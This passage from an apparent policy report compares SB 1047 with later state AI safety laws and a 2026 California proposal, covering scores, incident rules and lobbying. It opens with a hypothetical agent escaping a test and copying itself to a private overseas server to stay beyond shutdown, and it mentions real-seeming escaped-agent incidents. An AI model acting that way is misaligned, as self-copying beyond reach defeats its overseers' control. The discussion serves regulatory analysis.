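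Suppose a company discovers at noon on a Monday that an agent has escaped from a test and is running on a rented server. Under SB 53, the company doesn't have to tell the state if nobody has been hurt and no other clause applies. SB 1047 would have given it until Thursday noon if the escape demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the 2026 plan, it would have until Wednesday noon, or Tuesday noon if a catastrophe seemed imminent. The company can shut down its own systems, and the cloud provider can close the rented server. But if the agent has copied itself to a private machine in another country, neither a company's off switch nor a state order will stop it. The report treats a complete shutdown as a last resort.

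### Limits on AI systems that build their successors

The report also covers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state would have standby authority to cap such work if it created a material risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 had no rule on recursive self-improvement.

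In *Newsom: Call a Special Session on AI Safety*, the grassroots campaign AI Special Session objects to the report's statement, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately". The campaign wants legislators to impose one now, because it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

That is a real possibility, but the state would have to pick a limit with very little data, though the proposed disclosures would provide some. Computing power is also easier to measure than human input, since a company could have an employee approve every step of an automated project and claim that people were still in charge. The line is still hard to draw, because a programmer's ordinary coding assistant also helps build the next model. The standby power could be useless in an emergency unless legislators decide in advance who can impose a cap and what evidence that requires.

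### Where the plan goes beyond SB 1047 and where it stops short

The plan improves on the vetoed bill most by covering the period before release more thoroughly. Apart from its security and shutdown requirements, SB 1047's safeguards applied mostly once a developer used or released a model, but the 2026 break-ins happened during tests. Independent verifiers present throughout development might have noticed that a test environment was insecure, while a yearly auditor might have arrived months later.

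The plan also takes decisions away from the companies. SB 1047 would have let them judge first whether a risk was unreasonable. With state standards, verifiers could judge a company's precautions against those standards, and the state could act on an emergency even if the company denied there was one.

In other respects the plan is weaker than SB 1047, at least as presented. Neither the Governor of California nor CalMatters lists a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, a general duty to take reasonable care, or the bill's requirement that cloud operators identify customers who might be training a covered model. Both lists also omit clearer legal liability for harm, which the September article in CalMatters had named as one of the vetoed bill's main features.

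State standards could make up for some of this. If a standard required a model to pass a particular test before release, it would effectively ban models that failed. If it only required the company to run the test and disclose the result, the company could still release a model that failed. The choice between these standards may matter more than the emergency power that headlines about the report focused on, because officials would apply standards to every new model and might never order a shutdown.

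### From recommendations to bills

Newsom, a likely candidate for president in 2028, also offered the report as a template for federal law. He urged President Trump and Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

On 1 December, Newsom said four California lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He did not name them, but CalMatters pointed to two senators with relevant proposals. Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, which would put some of the report's central recommendations into law. Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development.

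Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would make major developers devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the figures and accept independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. KALW does not mention pacing, so this may be a separate bill or the same one described differently. SB 1047 had no such quota. At an assumed rate of 10%, a company with a research budget of $5 billion would have to spend $500 million on safety. Deciding what counts would be difficult because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its sales, and a company could meet much of the quota by relabelling work it already does.

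Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has more say than Newsom over what happens next. In November he called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He did not list limits on recursive self-improvement, but on his campaign page, *Artificial Intelligence*, he promised guardrails against harms that could emerge when AI "operates beyond human oversight", along with a process that gives industry a say. Both statements are broad enough to fit a strict bill or a mild one.

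Newsom also announced on 1 December that he would issue another executive order the following week to let agencies start preparing for the new laws before the Legislature passes them. An order can direct the agencies' work, but it can't create the shutdown power or put new duties on developers, and Becerra could withdraw it in January. Newsom said there was "no time to waste" and, CalMatters reported, bristled at a question about whether he was trying to influence the next administration.

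Even if members introduce the drafts when the new Legislature convenes on 7 December and pass an urgency law in January, the plan could not fully work right away. Newsom's September order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations. Those organisations must then apply, so on that schedule they could hardly start testing shutdown plans before the summer.

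### New York's RAISE Act 2.0

A New York proposal to strengthen the RAISE Act before the original takes effect in January 2027 became public in early November. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the new bill would penalize developers for each day a violation continues, by up to $1 million a day for a first violation and up to $3 million a day for later ones. The existing law caps the penalty for an entire violation at those same amounts. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation lasting 30 days would therefore rise from $3 million to $90 million.

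The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. This would partly close the gap that Governor Hochul opened when she replaced the original spending test with one based on revenue. A well-funded company with no revenue could again have full duties, but only if it had spent ten times as much as the June 2025 version required. The company in the earlier example, with its $150 million training run and no revenue, would still not have those duties.

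RAISE Act 2.0 would bring back the yearly outside audits that New York's legislators removed in 2025. A senior officer would have to certify the company's filings, much as SB 1047 would have required a senior executive to sign a statement of compliance. Developers would also have to report every quarter on research done by AI, a requirement similar to the disclosure proposed in California less than two weeks later.

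PYMNTS does not mention a state shutdown power, a ban on dangerous releases or a new definition of a critical safety incident. Unless the bill changes the definition that New York copied from SB 53, a developer could face daily fines for a late report but still not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

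## How much of SB 1047 reappears in later laws

The laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois each keep roughly a third of SB 1047. If the Legislature adopted Newsom's November 2026 plan, California's share would rise to about 70%. Both figures come from a provision-by-provision count and depend partly on how much a weakened provision should count.

### Thirteen provisions in five later texts

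The table compares each later measure with 13 provisions from the vetoed August 2024 text of SB 1047, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The coding is this report's own. A provision is "kept" if the later text does the same job at about the same strength, "narrowed" if it does only part of the job or covers fewer people or events, and "absent" if nothing in it does the job.

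In the table, a duty to describe a practice doesn't count as a duty to carry it out. The table therefore marks audits as absent from SB 53, which only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The last column shows California law as it would stand if legislators adopted the November plan and left the rest of SB 53 unchanged.

| SB 1047 provision | SB 53 | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended 2026 | SB 315 (Illinois) | November 2026 plan (not law) |
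|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Kept: 10^26 operations | Kept: 10^26 | Kept: 10^26 | Kept: 10^26 | Kept: SB 53's threshold stays |
| Cost threshold | Absent: revenue test instead | Kept: $100 million | Absent: revenue test | Absent: revenue test | Absent: revenue test |
| Duties before training | Narrowed: company follows its own security plan | Absent: duties start before deployment | Narrowed: as SB 53 | Narrowed: as SB 53 | Kept: state standards and tests during training |
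| Full shutdown | Absent: no duty to be able to stop a model | Absent: left out of first draft | Absent: as SB 53 | Absent: as SB 53 | Kept: regular tests, and state can order a shutdown |
| Safety framework | Narrowed: no minimum standard | Kept: must appropriately reduce risk | Narrowed: more detail, no minimum | Narrowed: no minimum | Kept: state sets the minimum |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Absent: company only reports its assessment | Kept: same test of unreasonable risk | Absent: amendment removed it | Absent: as SB 53 | Absent: not among the proposals |
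| Third-party audit | Absent: company describes its use of outsiders | Absent: cut before passage | Absent: as SB 53 | Narrowed: checks fewer duties | Kept: licensed verifiers |
| Incident reporting | Narrowed: 15 days, mostly after injury | Kept: 72 hours, before injury | Narrowed: 72 hours, mostly after injury | Narrowed: 72 hours, mostly after injury | Narrowed: 48 hours; adds loss of control, but not theft of weights |
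| Whistleblowers | Narrowed: safety staff only | Absent: cut before passage | Absent: no new protection | Narrowed: safety staff only | Narrowed: adds contractors and former staff |
| Penalties | Narrowed: up to $1 million | Narrowed: $10 million, then $30 million | Narrowed: $1 million, then $3 million | Narrowed: $1 million, then $3 million | Narrowed: SB 53's fines stay |
| Regulator | Narrowed: existing offices collect reports and advise | Absent: officials only receive documents | Kept: new office makes rules | Narrowed: existing agency collects reports and fees | Kept: state sets standards and licenses verifiers |
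| CalCompute | Kept: deadline a year later | Absent: no counterpart | Absent: no counterpart | Absent: dropped with another bill | Kept: adds a source of money |
| Duties on computing clusters | Absent: no duties on operators | Absent: left out of first draft | Absent: as SB 53 | Absent: as SB 53 | Narrowed: providers join shutdown plans, no identity checks |

A kept provision scores 1, a narrowed one 0.5 and an absent one 0. Five of the provisions in the table constrain conduct, meaning they make companies build, secure or release models differently: duties before training, full shutdown, the safety framework, the release ban and the duties on computing clusters. The others set the law's coverage, produce information, enforce the rules or create public bodies.

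| Scoring method | SB 53 | RAISE Act, passed | RAISE Act, amended | SB 315 | November plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows equal (out of 13) | 5 (38%) | 5.5 (42%) | 4 (31%) | 4.5 (35%) | 9 (69%) |
| Conduct rows count double (out of 18) | 6 (33%) | 7.5 (42%) | 5 (28%) | 5.5 (31%) | 12.5 (69%) |
| Conduct rows only (out of 5) | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 3.5 (70%) |
| Without the two thresholds (out of 11) | 4 (36%) | 3.5 (32%) | 3 (27%) | 3.5 (32%) | 8 (73%) |

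### How far to trust the scores

Counting conduct double leaves the five measures in the same order but widens the gap between New York's June 2025 bill and SB 53. Leaving out the thresholds puts SB 53 ahead, so the totals don't show which of the two was closer to SB 1047. The June bill kept five provisions whole and narrowed one, while SB 53 kept two whole (the compute threshold and CalCompute) and narrowed six. If a narrowed provision were worth a quarter of a point, the June bill would lead 5.25 to 3.5.

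Illinois has the only compulsory audits, but it scores lower than California because California gets a full point for CalCompute, which requires nothing of the companies that build models. Without that row, Illinois leads by 4.5 to 4.

The half point for duties before training is probably the most generous in the table. SB 1047 would have required appropriate security before training began, whereas the three enacted laws only require a company to follow the security plan it has written. Scoring that duty as absent would lower each law's total by half a point. The November plan would score 10, higher than it does here, if legislators also covered stolen weights and whistleblowers outside the safety staff, which the published accounts don't mention.

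The three enacted laws, SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315, overlap so much that together they cover little more of SB 1047 than any one of them does alone. Taking the best score in each row across the three gives only 6 out of 13. None of them has a shutdown duty, a release ban or duties on cluster operators.

The scores also measure how much of SB 1047 survived, not how strict a law is. SB 53's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use add nothing to its score because SB 1047 had no such reports. The August text had also already dropped some of the bill's earlier provisions. According to the June 2024 committee analysis of *SB 1047*, the bill then required developers and cluster operators to publish uniform prices, and let the attorney general ask a court to have a dangerous model and its weights deleted. Neither provision appears in the August text, so the count doesn't treat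 them as losses.

Two published comparisons of the enacted laws offer a partial check on the table. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That fits the table, where the framework and incident rows have the same score in all three. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, is a better test because it includes an item-by-item chart. The chart agrees with the table on thresholds, reporting deadlines, fines and audits. It lists the framework as "required" in each state, where the table says "narrowed", but it compares the laws with one another and not with SB 1047.

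Bailey also argues that lawmakers should begin with compulsory disclosure, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. If he is right, a low score may count in a law's favor. But SB 1047's shutdown duty only required developers to be able to stop their models and let them choose the method. His argument is stronger against a fixed compute threshold, which is the only provision that all five measures keep.

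Readers could also disagree about New York's June bill. The online commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* calls it "centrally a transparency bill", although the table lists a release ban among its provisions. Most of the bill did concern documents and reports. The ban was only one sentence long, but it would have been the bill's most powerful provision if the attorney general had used it.

### What the later laws lost

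In most of the narrowed rows, a duty to act became a duty to disclose. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they approach "applying mitigations" and to follow what they publish. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act also required test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, whereas SB 53 requires summaries. None of the enacted laws has a counterpart to SB 1047's duty to make a model's actions traceable to that model.

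The idea of a duty of care survives in SB 53's opening findings, which impose no obligations. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators say they want greater openness, "but collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". That reads like an admission that disclosure isn't enough. New York copied the sentence into its chapter amendment with "and" in place of "but", which makes the admission harder to notice.

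Developers also no longer face liability for running an unreasonable risk before it causes harm. The amended RAISE Act lets New York's attorney general sue a large developer on four grounds, none of which depends on how dangerous the model is: failing to publish or file a document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking its own framework. The section that grants this power provides only for fines, while the June text also allowed injunctions.

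Suppose a company finds that its new model substantially helps people make biological weapons. Its framework permits release anyway, and it publishes an accurate summary of the test results. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release on the ground that the risk was unreasonable. The company appears to have met every requirement of the amended New York law, so the attorney general would have to use another law.

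SB 1047 limited fines to 10% and then 30% of a model's computing cost, while the June version of the RAISE Act used flat sums of $10 million and $30 million. These sums nearly equal SB 1047's lowest limits, because the cheapest newly trained model it covered cost just over $100 million. This suggests that RAISE's sponsors applied SB 1047's percentages to its cost threshold, though they may just have chosen round numbers. An intermediate print from the New York State Senate has the flat sums but still contains the audits and whistleblower protections, so legislators changed the fines before cutting those sections.

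A flat limit on penalties is easier to apply because nobody has to estimate the market price of computing. But it shrinks relative to training costs as models get more expensive. For a training run costing $1 billion, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $100 million under SB 1047, $10 million under the June version and $1 million under the three enacted laws.

The last major change was in coverage, which the enacted laws base on a company's revenue instead of a model's training cost. This excluded some companies that SB 1047 would have covered and added others.

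| Company | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | The three enacted laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $150 million training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations; has no revenue | Full duties | Full duties | Basic duties only |
| Trains an equally large model for $80 million; earns $600 million a year | None | None | Full duties |
| Spends $50 million fine-tuning another company's covered model with 4 × 10^25 operations; earns $600 million a year | Full duties | None | Apparently none |

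The second company shows that the change also had a benefit. As computing gets cheaper, rich companies would have escaped SB 1047's duties unless legislators lowered its cost threshold, but the revenue test keeps them covered. The third company shows a gap in the new laws. SB 1047 had a separate, lower threshold for fine-tuning. SB 53 adds the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning to the total for its original training, but it seems to count only computing that the developer itself used. The New York amendment also dropped the June text's rule on models made by knowledge distillation.

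### How software finds copied passages

Reading for function, as the table does, requires judgement in every cell. Text alignment is more mechanical. A standard version is the Smith–Waterman method, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 for comparing biological molecules. Applied to bills, it works like this:

1. Remove capitals, punctuation and section numbers, so that each text is a plain sequence of words.
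2. Write one text down the side of a grid and the other across the top.
3. Give each cell the best score of any matching run that ends there. In this example, a matching pair of words adds 2 points, and replacing or skipping a word costs 1. A score that would fall below zero becomes zero, so a new run can start anywhere.
4. Find the highest score in the grid and trace the run back to its beginning.
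5. Keep the runs that score above a chosen level, and have a person read them.

If H(i, j) is the score for word i of one text and word j of the other, the rule for filling in a cell is:

H(i, j) = max{0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1}

Here s is 2 if the words match and −1 if they don't.

A short test compares the weapons clauses in SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" and SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk". SB 1047 has "the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon". SB 53 has the same words except for "release" in place of "use". Each matching word adds 2 to the score and the mismatch subtracts 1, so with 11 of the 12 words matching, the final score is 21.

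### Similar words with different effects

The alignment leaves out the words around the match. SB 1047's clause goes on to require that the weapon cause mass casualties, while SB 53's begins with a model "providing expert-level assistance". SB 1047 is therefore defining a harm, and SB 53 a risk. But SB 1047's main duties concerned an unreasonable *risk* of critical harm, so the difference matters less than it seems.

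A more important difference is that SB 1047 counted a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure if together they caused at least $500 million of damage, while SB 53 requires more than $1 billion from a single incident. If a model attacked 20 power companies and caused $60 million of damage at each, the total of $1.2 billion would have met SB 1047's test. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that these were 20 incidents, each far below the threshold. Another important difference is that SB 53 lacks SB 1047's final category of other harms of comparable severity.

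SB 53's definition is broader in two respects. It has a separate category for models that evade the control of their developer or user, which doesn't require conduct that would be a crime. It also has a narrower exception for publicly available information. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get from sources other than a covered model, which could include a smaller AI model. SB 53 excludes only information available from a source other than a foundation model, its term for general-purpose models of any size. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous advice by showing that a smaller general-purpose model gives it too.

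Changing one or two words can also alter a law's reach while barely affecting the alignment score. SB 1047 covered harm from models acting with "limited" human oversight, intervention or supervision. SB 53 keeps the same list but replaces "limited" with "no meaningful". If an employee reads an agent's activity log once a day, oversight is limited, but a court might still find it meaningful.

### Stock phrases and false matches

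Legislators often list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so the score of 21 is weak evidence of copying. If the software ignored the six words from "chemical" to "weapon", the score would fall to 9. Researchers can correct for all such phrases by counting how often each phrase appears across all bills and giving common ones less weight.

Definitions cause worse errors. SB 1047 defines a "person" with a 29-word list of legal entities that starts with individuals and proprietorships and ends with groups acting in concert. California's campaign finance law has long used almost the same list. SB 1047's 29 words appear in both the passed and the amended RAISE Act, for a score of 58. A program that added up matching words would give this definition more weight than the weapons clauses, though the definition has nothing to do with what either state wanted AI developers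 to do. It would also report the same match before and after Hochul removed the release ban.

In the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act reproduced by AGORA, an incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. SB 53 lists the same items in the same order, and SB 1047 has no such list. The shared phrase "short and plain statement" proves little by itself, because the federal rules for starting a lawsuit use it too, but a match on all three items is much less likely to be a coincidence.

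The dates suggest that California took this wording from New York. New York's Legislature passed its bill on 12 June 2025, and Wiener added incident reporting to SB 53 on 8 July. The oversight clause fits the same pattern. An intermediate version of New York's bill had "limited human intervention", and the version passed in June had "no meaningful human intervention". SB 53 then combined New York's "meaningful" with SB 1047's longer list of nouns. SB 53's damage figure of $1 billion also matches New York's, while SB 1047's was $500 million.

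Some of the California text that Hochul substituted for New York's bill in December had probably come from New York originally, or the same advocates may have supplied it to both states. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the Secure AI Project among SB 53's sponsors, and a member of that group later helped shape the Illinois bill. Text alignment can show that two bills share a passage, but not whether a legislator copied it from another state's bill or an advocate brought the same draft to both states.

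## Coalitions, opponents and precedent after the veto

On the day of the veto, SB 1047's three sponsors promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on AI safety legislation. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that champions a bill, while the legislator who carries the bill is its author. Two of the three, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53 a year later. The Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as a sponsor.

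| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead legislators | Wiener | Wiener | Bores and Gounardes | Edly-Allen and Didech |
| Sponsors or drafters | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Bores wrote the first draft | Secure AI Project helped shape it |
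| Anthropic | Thought benefits probably outweighed costs | Supported | Welcomed the final version | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No registered position | Welcomed the final version | Supported |
| Organised opponents | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and others | Chamber of Progress; California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet unless amended | American Innovators Network | TechNet objected to audits |

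The people involved changed less between SB 1047 and SB 53 than the list of sponsors suggests. Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, spoke for SB 1047 in an August 2024 release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. He later campaigned for SB 53 as general counsel of Encode. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, wrote a 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Their collaboration connects the new sponsor to the old one, but it doesn't show that the project grew out of the SB 1047 campaign.

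In Illinois, the link to SB 1047 is a legislator. Representative Didech's unsuccessful 2025 bill borrowed from SB 1047, and Dougherty names him as the House sponsor of SB 315.

### Who registered for and against

California's committees publish lists of organisations that have taken a formal position on a bill. The table compares the California State Assembly's June 2024 list for SB 1047 with the list for SB 53 from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). It counts Encode's three 2025 entries as one.

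| Position | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 39 | 54 |
| Support if amended | 2 | 0 |
| Oppose unless amended | 2 | 4 |
| Oppose | 19 | 5 |

Only ten of SB 1047's 39 supporters were also on SB 53's list of supporters, if the national and state arms of Economic Security count as one organisation. The ten included the union SEIU California and the AI safety group Redwood Research. Many of those missing were start-ups, investors and student groups, which may simply not have registered again. The privacy group Oakland Privacy moved from conditional support for SB 1047 to full support for SB 53.

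SB 53's new supporters came from a wider range of causes and included the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Future of Life Institute. The University of California also supported the bill and had a direct interest in it, because SB 53 would place CalCompute there if possible. Wiener therefore kept a core of campaigners from SB 1047 but had to recruit most of the coalition anew. However, the June 2024 list of SB 1047's supporters predates the final votes, and a later list might show more overlap.

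The opposition shrank from 21 organisations to nine, all of which had been on the 2024 list, assuming that "Business Software Association" means BSA, the software trade group. The 12 that dropped out included associations of fuel retailers, land title companies and insurance administrators, none of which trains frontier models. These groups had probably worried about what a new kind of liability might mean for other industries. The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against the expansion of lawsuits, also dropped out. Wiener had advertised SB 53 as a bill with "no liability", so these groups had little to oppose.

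### Anthropic's conditional support

CalMatters counted Anthropic among SB 1047's supporters, but the company's position was more guarded. It had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they partly made the changes it wanted. On 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain of this.

Anthropic still objected to several provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the breadth of the whistleblower protections and the requirement that cloud operators check their customers. It also worried that the state would set binding rules for auditors and that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred. SB 53 removed or softened most of these provisions, which is enough to explain why Anthropic fully supported it.

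A weaker bill less fully explains why Anthropic supported Illinois's law in 2026, since that law has a 72-hour reporting deadline and compulsory audits. The Illinois deadline is less demanding than SB 1047's because most incidents become reportable only after someone is hurt. Anthropic's support for audits was not a reversal, because in 2024 it had named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

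In one respect, Anthropic settled for less in SB 53 than it had called essential. In its 2024 letter, it warned that under transparency rules alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 fines a company for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum for what the framework must contain. Anthropic may have supported the imperfect bill because it expected Newsom to veto a better one.

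### OpenAI and the wish for one standard

OpenAI's position shifted further. In a letter to Wiener, also dated 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 but raised few objections to particular duties. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks and technological competition with China. He saw a role for states on issues such as biased hiring, deepfakes and data centres.

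By April 2026, OpenAI accepted that states could lead on frontier safety too. Dougherty reported that Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could help create "a de facto national direction of travel" by adopting aligned frameworks. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

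Both statements are consistent with wanting a single standard. Kwon's main complaint had been about "a patchwork of state laws", and by 2026 the leading states had largely copied one another. The federal alternative had also become less promising after President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. In 2024, OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) had both cited work under that order as a reason for California to hold back, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had warned Newsom that SB 1047 would duplicate federal efforts.

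A wish for one standard can't fully explain OpenAI's support for SB 315, because Illinois's audit requirement made the three laws less alike. The content of the laws must also have mattered. None of them bans a dangerous release, and OpenAI also backed a separate Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for mass harm. The company had therefore accepted state disclosure rules and outside audits, but not SB 1047's approach to responsibility.

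Public pressure is harder to assess because companies rarely admit to yielding to it. Niedermeyer testified three months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the alarm over escaped AI agents cannot explain her testimony. The letters also don't suggest that either company changed its mind about the danger. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, and OpenAI already treated chemical, biological and nuclear risks as questions of national security.

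### Google, Meta and the trade associations

Google and Meta both wrote to Wiener about SB 1047, and Meta told him that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* reported that both companies argued the bill misunderstood their industry. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* gave the companies' formal positions during the Assembly hearings: Google opposed the bill unless amended, Meta had "concerns", and IBM opposed it outright.

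None of these three companies was on the SB 53 lists in September 2025, but that doesn't show they were neutral. Transformer found in 2024 that every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against SB 1047 or belonged to an association that did. A company can stay silent on a bill, or even praise it, while its membership fees help fund an association's campaign against it.

The industry associations softened their stance. In August 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix SB 1047. It compared the bill to holding an engine designer liable for any dangerous car someone else built around the engine. A year later, the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for his amendments to SB 53 and asked for further changes.

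Some of their requests continued the argument over SB 1047. They wanted SB 53 to make clear that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unconnected company has substantially modified, which was the point of the engine comparison. They also complained that SB 53 covered only large developers, whereas in 2024 the Chamber had attacked SB 1047 under a heading that said the bill was *not* limited to large developers. The two complaints are partly consistent, because the Chamber had argued both that SB 1047 would hurt small firms that build on large models and that it missed dangerous models that were cheap to train. Still, the Chamber objected to both the wider bill and the narrower one, and it may not have wanted either.

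### From lobbying to election spending

SB 1047's opponents mostly used lobbying and public argument. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the Chamber of Progress gathered statements against the bill from researchers and groups such as the AI Alliance, which called the bill's requirements technically infeasible.

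After the veto, some of the same opponents put money into elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee that favours a national framework for AI over separate state laws. It had more than $100 million in promised funding, roughly 400 times what the American Innovators Network had committed to lobbying contracts in New York, though the committee had to cover races across the country. Meta set up its own political committees.

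In November 2025, Leading the Future named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. It began advertising against him in the week that Governor Hochul sent back her rewrite of his bill. OpenAI welcomed the eventual compromise on the bill while its president, Brockman, was helping to fund the attacks on Bores. Brockman gave the money personally, and his views may differ from the company's. But anyone who reads only OpenAI's public statements will miss part of the opposition to state AI laws.

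Supporters of regulation also started to spend. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules.

The committee probably singled out one legislator to warn others. Later votes in state legislatures are a better measure of whether the warning worked than a single congressional race, because voters choose a candidate for many reasons. In May 2026, after months of such advertising, the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, which included compulsory audits. The money may have had more influence on governors and members of Congress, whose campaigns cost more, or on bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

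### SB 1047 as the yardstick

When the Assembly considered SB 53, nearly everyone compared it with SB 1047. According to the transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener began his July 2025 presentation to the committee by recalling the previous year's "comprehensive AI safety legislation." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its September analysis with the vetoed bill.

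Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch" measure in August 2024, but opponents rejected that description. He and the committee's staff later used almost the same words for SB 53. The description was more convincing in 2025 because anyone could compare SB 53 with SB 1047, a stricter bill that had passed both houses.

By the time of SB 53, some people remembered SB 1047 as stricter than it had been. Anthropic criticised the earlier bill as prescriptive in its letter supporting SB 53, yet in 2024 it had praised the bill for letting developers decide the details of their own safety protocols. Its complaint then about prescriptive guidance had concerned the Frontier Model Division, which legislators removed before the final votes. SB 53 therefore benefited from being compared with the controversy over SB 1047 as well as with the text that Newsom vetoed.

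### The radical flank effect and its opposite

SB 1047 may have had what sociologists call a radical flank effect, in which a stronger demand from one part of a movement changes how people respond to a weaker one. The effect is positive if the weaker demand becomes easier to accept, and negative if the stronger demand discredits it. Herbert Haines developed the idea in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), which found that moderate civil rights organisations received more money as militant groups became prominent.

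A bold proposal can increase support for a modest one by making it look more reasonable. The evidence for this is mixed when the bold proposal's supporters use ordinary methods. In online experiments, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a group's radical tactics, such as property destruction, increased support for moderates in the same movement, but a radical agenda alone did not. SB 1047's supporters pursued a strong demand through hearings and votes, so this result gives little reason to expect that the bill increased public support for SB 53.

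The effect can also work through bargaining. Suppose a mild law would cost a company $5 million a year and a strict one $50 million. If the strict law has no chance of passing, the company saves money by blocking the mild one. But if blocking it leaves a 20% chance of the strict law, the expected cost of blocking is $10 million a year, so accepting the mild law is cheaper. In this example, accepting is cheaper whenever the chance of the strict law is above 10%.

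The clearest case is in New York, where AI companies urged Hochul to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, a law that the main trade associations had opposed or wanted to amend only months earlier. The companies were responding to the immediate threat of the RAISE Act, but Bores had modelled it on SB 1047, so the vetoed bill contributed indirectly to the pressure on them. The evidence is weaker in California. SB 53 met less opposition than SB 1047, but it also required much less, and opponents might have objected just as little if SB 1047 had never existed.

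The example leaves out the risk to companies that a mild law can become the starting point for a stricter one, as the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 suggests. A company that expects this may fight even a modest bill, which would help explain why some associations never dropped their opposition.

There are signs of a negative effect too. Anthropic warned Newsom in 2024 that one of the worst outcomes for the field would be for people to associate preventing catastrophes with "burdensome or illogical rules". It thought SB 1047's supporters had underrated this danger until very late, and that the bill had attracted more opposition as a result. Wiener's cautious start with SB 53 in early 2025 is consistent with that view.

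The veto seems to have hurt the prospects of some SB 1047 provisions more than others. No state has since enacted the bill's duty of reasonable care or its ban on unreasonably risky releases, but audit requirements returned within two years, perhaps partly because opponents had focused their public campaign on liability and the future of open models and had said less about audits.

Newsom's plan of November 2026 would let the state shut down a model before any court hearing. SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to stop their own models now looks mild by comparison. Legislators who find the governor's plan too strong could propose that requirement as a compromise.

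## What became of other vetoed AI bills

Newsom vetoed at least six other proposals on AI and automation between 2023 and 2025, and two of them also led to laws. SB 1047's return within a year was therefore not unusual, but its successor differed more from the vetoed bill than the other two successors did from theirs.

### Which bills count

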